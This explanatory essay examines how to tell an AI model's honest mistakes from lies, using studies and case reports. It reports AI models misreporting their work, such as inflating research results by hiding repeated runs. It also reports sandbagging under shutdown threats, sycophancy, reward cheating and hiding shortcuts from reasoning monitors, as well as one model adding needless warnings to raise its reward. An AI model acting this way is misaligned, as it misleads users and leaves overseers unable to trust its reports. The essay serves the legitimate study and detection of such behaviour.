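Even a well-defined rate does not show what caused an error. Artificial Analysis describes its figure as a tendency to guess, but a model that had learned a wrong date from its training text and had high confidence in it would get the same grade as one that picked a wrong date at random. The test also counts correct guesses as knowledge. And a model that answers at 60% confidence may just interpret "confident" less strictly than one that answers only at 90%. Explaining why GPT-6.2 Astra answers so often would also require a measure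 of its confidence.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

Missing knowledge cannot explain every false answer. Sometimes a model gets a question wrong in one conversation and right in another. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) studies cases in which a model also appears certain of its wrong answer. Three conditions have to hold:

1. The model knows the correct answer.
2. It gives a wrong answer to the prompt under study.
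3. Its certainty in the wrong answer exceeds a set threshold.

The paper draws on a method by Simhi and colleagues to establish that a model knows an answer. They ask the model each question several times, both with some randomness in its choice of words and with the model always choosing the most probable next word. They keep only the questions it consistently gets right, then look for prompts to which it still gives a wrong answer.

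*HACK* (2025) uses the term "certainty misalignment" for confident errors that a model makes even though it has the correct facts. Earlier studies had found that false answers tend to come with low certainty, which suggests that users could filter them out by ignoring uncertain answers, but this filter would miss certainty misalignment. *HACK* also separates these errors from confident errors that occur because the model never learned the right answer. More training on the facts might correct errors caused by missing information, but would be less likely to help when the model already has the facts and fails to use them.

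*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tests whether a model knows an answer by rewording the question without adding hints. If the model gives a wrong answer to every version and never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation". If it gets the original wording wrong but at least one other version right, the error is a "semantic illusion". For example, a model may say that a pound of lead is heavier than a pound of feathers, but answer correctly when asked to compare the weights of two one-pound parcels.

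One right answer in several attempts is weak evidence of knowledge when guessing is easy. If a model guesses at random each time on a question with four options, it has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five rewordings. Its chance of being right all five times is only 0.1%, so the consistency that Simhi and colleagues require is much stronger evidence. The difference hardly matters when the question asks for a birthday, because five guesses would include the right date only about 1% of the time.

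The two definitions also leave out a case. A model may give a wrong answer to the original question, output "I'm not sure" for a reworded version, and never give the right answer. It lacks the knowledge and can express doubt, but does so only for some wordings. This is closer to a fault in reporting confidence than to either confabulation or semantic illusion.

A speaker can make an error despite knowing the truth and still not be lying. For example, people sometimes call a friend by her sister's name even though they know her own, with no intent to deceive. Pasternack and Roth's LieLCA does not account for intent, so it could classify such errors as lies.

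#### Internal and stated confidence

A model may also have information about its uncertainty that its reply does not reflect. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answers are right, as do its answers to questions about its own knowledge. Differences between repeated answers are a cruder signal. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three attempts, so it cannot have assigned a high probability to all of them, yet it stated each one without expressing doubt.

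Suppose a model is asked for a date 100 times and answers "3 July" in 20 attempts and other dates in the rest, always without hedging. Its answers suggest an internal confidence of about 20% in "3 July", but a user would infer one close to 100% from the unhedged wording. Whether this counts as misreporting depends on whether the model can use that uncertainty in its decisions. If the uncertainty also makes the model look up the date when it has a search tool, then it influences the model's choices and the model is leaving it out of its replies. If the uncertainty only affects which date the model gives, the model may have no estimate of its own confidence to report.

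Internal probabilities are not always a good guide either. OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for preferred answers. Later training can therefore distort a model's probabilities as well as its words, so someone who relies on the probabilities instead may still overestimate how likely an answer is to be correct.

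### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to adopt a user's view because the user holds it. Suppose a user asks which of two painters made a picture, and the model correctly names the first. The user replies that she is fairly sure it was the second, and the model apologises and agrees. If someone asks the same question in a new conversation, the model names the first painter again, so its knowledge apparently did not change. Some models in the HAUNT test similarly gave in to insistent users.

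A user's opinion can be good evidence, so changing an answer in response to it is not always sycophancy. Suppose the model is 90% sure that it was the first painter, and users who object in this way are right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, its odds on the first painter should fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, a probability of 69%. It should keep its answer but express more doubt. If it had been only 60% sure, its confidence should fall to 27%, and it should change its answer. A model that changes its answer at 69% gives the user's view more weight than the evidence justifies, and if it then agrees without reservation, it also overstates its confidence.

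Training can reward agreement in much the same way that it can reward guessing. If the people who rate answers prefer those that match their own opinions, training will reward the model for agreeing with them even when they are wrong. The model may then learn which answer a user wants while keeping the information it needs to give the right one.

The harm comes from the user treating the model's agreement as independent evidence. Suppose she is 60% sure of her view and believes that the model gives an independent answer that is right 90% of the time. When it agrees, she should become 93% sure. But if the model would have agreed with whatever view she had stated, its agreement is not evidence, and she should still be 60% sure. She can avoid this by asking before she reveals her opinion, ideally in a new conversation.

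It is less clear whether the model was dishonest. Its answer in the new conversation suggests that it still had the right information when it agreed with her. But its reply was based partly on her objection, which may have changed its estimate as well as its words. The model would then resemble the art expert who sincerely comes to share each client's view, and its fault would be that it is too easily persuaded.

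## Telling a mistaken AI system from a dishonest one

Agreeing with a user is only one possible cause of a confident error. Suppose a doctor asks a language model whether any trial has linked a certain drug to liver damage. One trial has, but the model replies that a different trial, from 2014, found no link, and it names the authors and journal of this 2014 trial, which does not exist.

The model may have lacked information about the real trial and produced a plausible one instead. It may have had the information but made an error. It may have given the answer someone seemed to want, because the doctor said he hoped the drug was safe or because graders had rewarded reassuring answers. Or it may have meant to mislead the doctor, for instance because the drug's maker had trained it to protect sales.

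A single invented citation is consistent with all four explanations, and even a long record of right and wrong answers may not distinguish them. Five tests can help because the explanations predict different results on them.

| Explanation | Ask again neutrally | Ask many times | Change the incentive | Ask for its confidence separately | Examine its internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It did not know | Does not name the real trial | Invents a different trial each time | No change when the motive goes | Low, if it can judge its own knowledge | No trace of the real trial |
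| It knew but slipped | Usually names the real trial | Mostly names the real trial | No change when the motive goes | Low for the invented trial | Traces of the real trial |
| It said what someone wanted | Names the real trial | Denies the link whenever the doctor states his hope | The answer follows the doctor's view or the reward | Lower than the first answer implied | Traces of the real trial |
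| It meant to mislead | Names the real trial, unless it keeps up the lie | Denies the link nearly every time | The denial stops when it no longer pays | High, if it keeps up the lie | Traces of the real trial, and perhaps of deception |

A model that learned a false claim from its training text will repeat that claim consistently and with high confidence, much like a dishonest model that keeps telling the same lie.

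The change in incentive also has to be specific. A penalty for every false answer would discourage both guessing and lying, but hiding what the doctor hopes to hear removes only a reason to please him. If the model reports the link once the doctor says he expects one, it was probably following his view. If it denies the link whatever he hopes, and stops only when the drug's sales are not at stake, an intention to mislead is more likely.

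### One update with invented numbers

Suppose that 10% of errors like this one are lies, meaning that the model knew of the real trial and chose to deny the link, whether to please or to mislead. The other 90% are mistakes, meaning that it did not know or slipped. Suppose also that a neutral question brings out the right answer in 80% of lies and 10% of mistakes. These figures are invented. If the model now names the real trial, Bayes' rule gives

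$$P(\text{lie} \mid \text{right answer}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.08}{0.17} \approx 0.47$$

The probability of a lie has risen from 10% to 47%, but a mistake is still slightly more likely. In 100 such errors, the system would answer the neutral question correctly in eight of the 10 lies and nine of the 90 mistakes.

The result depends heavily on how common slips are. If half of all mistakes were slips, and the neutral question corrected 80% of slips but no other mistakes, it would correct 40% of all mistakes. The probability of a lie would then rise only to 18%.

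If the model still does not name the real trial, the probability of a lie falls to about 2%. This estimate assumes that liars seldom keep up their story. If the neutral question exposed just 20% of lies, a wrong answer would lower the probability only from 10% to 9%.

If the neutral question gets the right answer, the doctor can run a second test by asking twenty times with his hope stated and twenty times without it. Suppose the false denial appears almost only when he states his hope, and that this pattern occurs in 60% of the remaining cases of lying but 5% of the remaining cases of error. The probability of a lie then rises from 47% to 91%.

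### Asking again and changing the incentive

Like MASK, later studies use the neutral question to decide which falsehoods count as lies. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, by Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), compares methods in five settings where Claude models lie. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers a multiple-choice question correctly when the question is neutral, but wrongly when the user says he wants to steal a neighbour's wifi password. To check that the model knew the answer, the researchers sampled 20 replies to the neutral question and required at least 75% to be right. A model that guessed at random each time between two options would pass 2% of the time. The researchers counted the model as honest on a question if pressure lowered its accuracy by less than 20 percentage points.

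Even with such checks, the labels are uncertain. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used the same kind of comparison to label about 200,000 answers in 12 settings. They then had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case, and about 25% of them changed. Many of the changed labels concerned sycophancy. A hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed a model's answer at random, towards the user's view or away from it, and the original labels had counted every change towards it as sycophancy. To estimate sycophancy, a tester should therefore subtract the rate at which answers move away from the user's view from the rate at which they move towards it.

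A role can also change what a model believes. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a company's spokesperson may hold different beliefs about a product recall while it plays the part. Its answers in different conversations would then contradict each other without any of them being a lie.

Repeated sampling can reveal knowledge that a model usually withholds. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Qwen3 models, which state falsehoods about topics censored in China but occasionally answer correctly. Unless the model is likely to have guessed them, even a few correct answers suggest that it has the information, but they don't show why it usually withholds it.

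Changing an AI system's incentives can help show why it misbehaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that rewarded cheating. Outside graded tasks, the model behaved much like an ordinary Claude and refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that they would grade it and making the grader visible. Because the prospect of a grade changed its behavior, the likely cause was a learned habit of pursuing rewards rather than a general wish to do harm. The experiment concerned misconduct, not false statements, but the same comparison would work for an invented citation.

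### Asking a model whether it lied

A tester can also ask the model directly. Wang and colleagues showed models transcripts of their own answers and asked them to score how likely each was to contain a falsehood. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.82, and it rose to 0.88 when they first trained the models on examples of honesty. A model that had learned to lie about something could usually still recognise the lie when it read the transcript as an outsider.

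Newer results show that asking a model whether it lied works better with some models than others. Hopkins and colleagues found that a simple question gave an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 for Qwen3-235B, but between 0.46 and 0.80 for Gemma-3-27B, depending on the kind of lie and the wording. Models of every size did better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues then trained Gemma models to answer the question correctly. This raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data, but on new kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than without training.

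Some failures to admit a falsehood may be honest. In one setting, models learned from examples that a star marked the correct option. When Hopkins and colleagues put the star beside a wrong option, models sometimes chose it and then gave a plausible explanation that never mentioned the star. The part of the computation that wrote the explanation may have had no information about why the model chose that option. If so, honesty training could not make the model report the reason.

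#### Training models to confess

OpenAI has trained models to volunteer such admissions. After its main answer, the model writes a second output, called a confession, which a grader rewards only for honesty. A model that cheated keeps its reward for the task and earns another for admitting what it did. The researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line (quoted in Willison, 2026) and argue that a model is less likely to game the confession reward than the task reward.

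In an example published by OpenAI, the instructions required sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", but the first one did not have 12 words. In its confession, the model listed the instruction, reported that it had failed to follow it and explained why. The false labels probably came from bad counting rather than dishonesty. A confession can therefore be useful even if it doesn't show whether the model lied or made a mistake.

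*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that its method left few cases of misbehaviour unreported. The paper also describes related work in which training models to admit simple factual mistakes made them more likely to admit hidden aims.

A model may also confess to something it did not do. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested 14 models with hidden behaviours and found that confession rates varied greatly with the behaviour and the question. A control model with no hidden behaviour gave a specific, alarming confession, and its details depended largely on the question. An investigator should therefore treat a confession as a lead to check, and avoid questions that suggest what to confess.

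There is less evidence on asking for confidence separately. Wang and colleagues tested something similar on a model they had trained to solve maths problems badly unless the prompt contained a password. After the model gave a solution, they had it write the user's reply. In these replies, the model described 77% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but also 40% of its correct ones. If half of the solutions are wrong, a reply describing a solution as wrong raises the probability of an error only from 50% to 66%.

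### Looking for lies inside the model

Questioning a model depends on its cooperation, so researchers have tried examining its internal activity instead. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score. Researchers fit the formula to examples of honest and dishonest answers and then apply it to new answers.

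In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute re-examined a well-known deception probe that Apollo Research published in early 2025. In the original test, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found a fault in the code that set the cutoff. When they corrected the fault, the share of deceptive answers caught fell to 73.2%.

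Such a probe is less useful when lies are rare. If one answer in ten is a lie, and the corrected figures hold, 89% of the answers the probe flags will be lies. If one in a thousand is a lie, that share falls to 7%.

Cooney and colleagues also tested detectors on models that had learned to lie through training. They made 13 versions of two Qwen models. One version invents academic citations when answering questions about AI safety, then denies doing so. They kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew of the behaviour it was denying. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

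| Detector | Lies that a prompt asked for | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read at the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Word probabilities for unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another language model that read the transcripts, including the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but the comparison favours it because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that the reasoning revealed. The Apollo probe was also better than its score suggests. Its AUROC on the trained liars was 0.75, so it still tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers, but a cutoff set on ordinary answers did not work well for these models.

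One explanation for the drop is that probes learn features of the situation in which a lie occurs, such as a role or a style of writing. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained a separate probe for each of 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe was among the three best for its own kind in only half of the cases. Wang and colleagues abandoned their probes after poor early results in two settings, because asking the model worked better. However, they found one internal feature that tracked the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and it identified every lie in the setting with harmful requests. Detecting what a model knows may therefore be easier than detecting deception in general.

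### Feigned inability

A dishonest model can also look incompetent by claiming not to know the answer or by performing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues told models playing chess that they would be permanently shut down if their rating went above 1,200. In one example, the model chose the worse of two moves and stood by it when asked whether it was the best available. Detectors trained on other kinds of lies hardly ever caught such cases, but one trained on false denials of another ability did well on chess.

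The problem is hardest when a lie and an honest answer use the same words. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied replies in which models denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Llama 3.3 70B gave the exact reply "I do not know the answer." 190 times. Earlier tests had shown that it knew the answer in 78 of these cases but not in the other 112.

Al Zami and colleagues built a detector for this as follows:

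1. They collected 60 questions whose answers the model knew and 60 that nobody could answer.
2. They wrote the same denial after every question, so that differences in wording could not affect the result.
3. They averaged the model's activations over each group and took the difference between the two averages.
4. They scored each new denial by how closely its activations matched the pattern for known answers.

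The scores separated false denials from identically worded honest ones on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on a fourth. In a broader test covering several kinds of lie, Al Zami and colleagues set six detectors to wrongly flag 1% of honest answers, and none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

Testers can expose feigned inability by comparing a model's performance across conditions, if they include one in which it performs normally. One of Cooney and colleagues' models does badly on maths questions in English but normally in any other language, so a tester who asked only in English would conclude that it was bad at maths.

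Retraining a model on a few correct solutions is another way to test whether it is hiding an ability. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports an experiment in which one team trained a model to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when instructed to. Another team then trained the model to imitate ten correct solutions, which restored between 83% and 99% of its real performance in maths, science and programming. Ten examples are too few to teach olympiad mathematics, so the improvement is strong evidence that the model already had the ability.

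Rewarding the model for answers that a weaker model judged correct almost never worked on its own. The model learned to write convincing wrong answers. Training it first to imitate the weaker model's solutions, and then with rewards, recovered 88 to 99% of its performance. The test is less informative when retraining changes nothing, because the model may still be hiding the ability or may never have had it.

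### A real case: overstated research results

Several of these tests apply to a case that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training method, and gave each 3,000 hours on specialised processors. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent method by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

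Both models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would make a useless method look good. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only briefly and only for some measures, and Sol did not mention them. Both also presented their methods as new and barely acknowledged existing work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had drawn on it.

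Both models recognised in their reasoning that the repeats would raise their scores without improving the method, so ignorance does not explain the inflated scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This reasoning is better evidence than a later confession because the models produced it while doing the work.

The omissions Owen and Bye describe could be slips in writing up a long project, but they all made the results look better. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, fits the same pattern. It probably knew the human method from its training data and searched the code it was given for the method's name, but it did not mention the method in its account.

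The most natural explanation is that the models were trying to satisfy a grader, since the task was to beat a given score. Other evidence makes this more plausible for Sol. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that Sol had sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. The evaluation group METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any public model it had previously tested.

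The published evidence does not show whether either model meant to deceive its readers. Owen and Bye leave open whether the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. Researchers could give the models the same experimental records and ask for several write-ups, rewarding a high score in some and giving equal credit for an accurate report of failure in others. If the models mentioned the repeated runs only in the second group, the reward for a high score would be the likely cause of the omission. Researchers could also ask the models in a new conversation how much of the gain came from repeated runs.

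Owen and Bye say that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so a test only for explicit falsehoods, such as MASK, would have detected little wrong. In Demolombe's terms, the models failed in cooperativity, because they left out facts that a reader needed. Whether the models were dishonest or confused hardly mattered for Epoch's measurement, because Epoch had to exclude the inflated gains and check every result in either case.

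### Penalties that silence self-reports

The Epoch case depended on models writing down what they were doing, and training can remove this evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

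Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and produced no model that Google released.

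A reader who counted only admitted shortcuts would have concluded that the model was cheating less. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 20% of solutions used a shortcut both before and after the penalty took effect. A solution whose reasoning mentioned no shortcut would then have had a 2.7% chance of containing one before the penalty and an 8.3% chance afterwards, so the lack of an admission became weaker evidence that the model hadn't cheated.

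The model may have stopped writing down steps that lowered its score without intending any effect on the reader, so this does not show that it had learned to conceal. The practical danger is similar, because someone who trusts the reasoning will be misled either way.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the model did not know about the trial, it needs a better source of information, such as a medical database, and credit for abstaining when a search finds nothing. A stronger instruction to be honest would help only if the model could already tell that it was guessing.

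If a model has the facts it needs but sometimes makes mistakes, the doctor can ask the question several times in separate conversations and take the most common answer. This works only if the model is usually right. If the model tells the same falsehood every time, asking repeatedly would give him false confidence in it.

If the model told the doctor what he wanted to hear, he can avoid revealing which answer he hopes for, and developers can change what they reward. Wang and colleagues trained their lying models on honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception, and average honesty across the five settings rose from 27% to 52%. Adding prompts that called for honesty raised it to 65%. Like MASK, these settings are designed to provoke lies.

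Rewards for honesty can also have unintended effects. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón*, Claude Mythos Preview learned during training to add many warnings and qualifications because they raised its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a version from three days earlier and changed the training tasks. If every answer is qualified, users can't tell from the qualifications which answers are less reliable, so a better reward would depend on the model's calibration.

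Some results from late 2026 suggest that developers can reduce cheating for rewards. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark of 25 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. At 0.8%, an agent with a thousand such opportunities a day would still cheat about eight times a day.

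If a model may mean to mislead, its own reports can't be the main safeguard. A doctor can look up every trial the model cites, and a company can give the model only permissions whose misuse it could detect and undo. Developers might also use a lie detector in training and penalise the answers it flags. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that this can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught most lies, when the model learned from existing examples instead of its own attempts, and when training kept it close to its original behaviour. Developers who try this should keep a second detector out of training to check whether the model has stopped lying or has only learned to evade the first.
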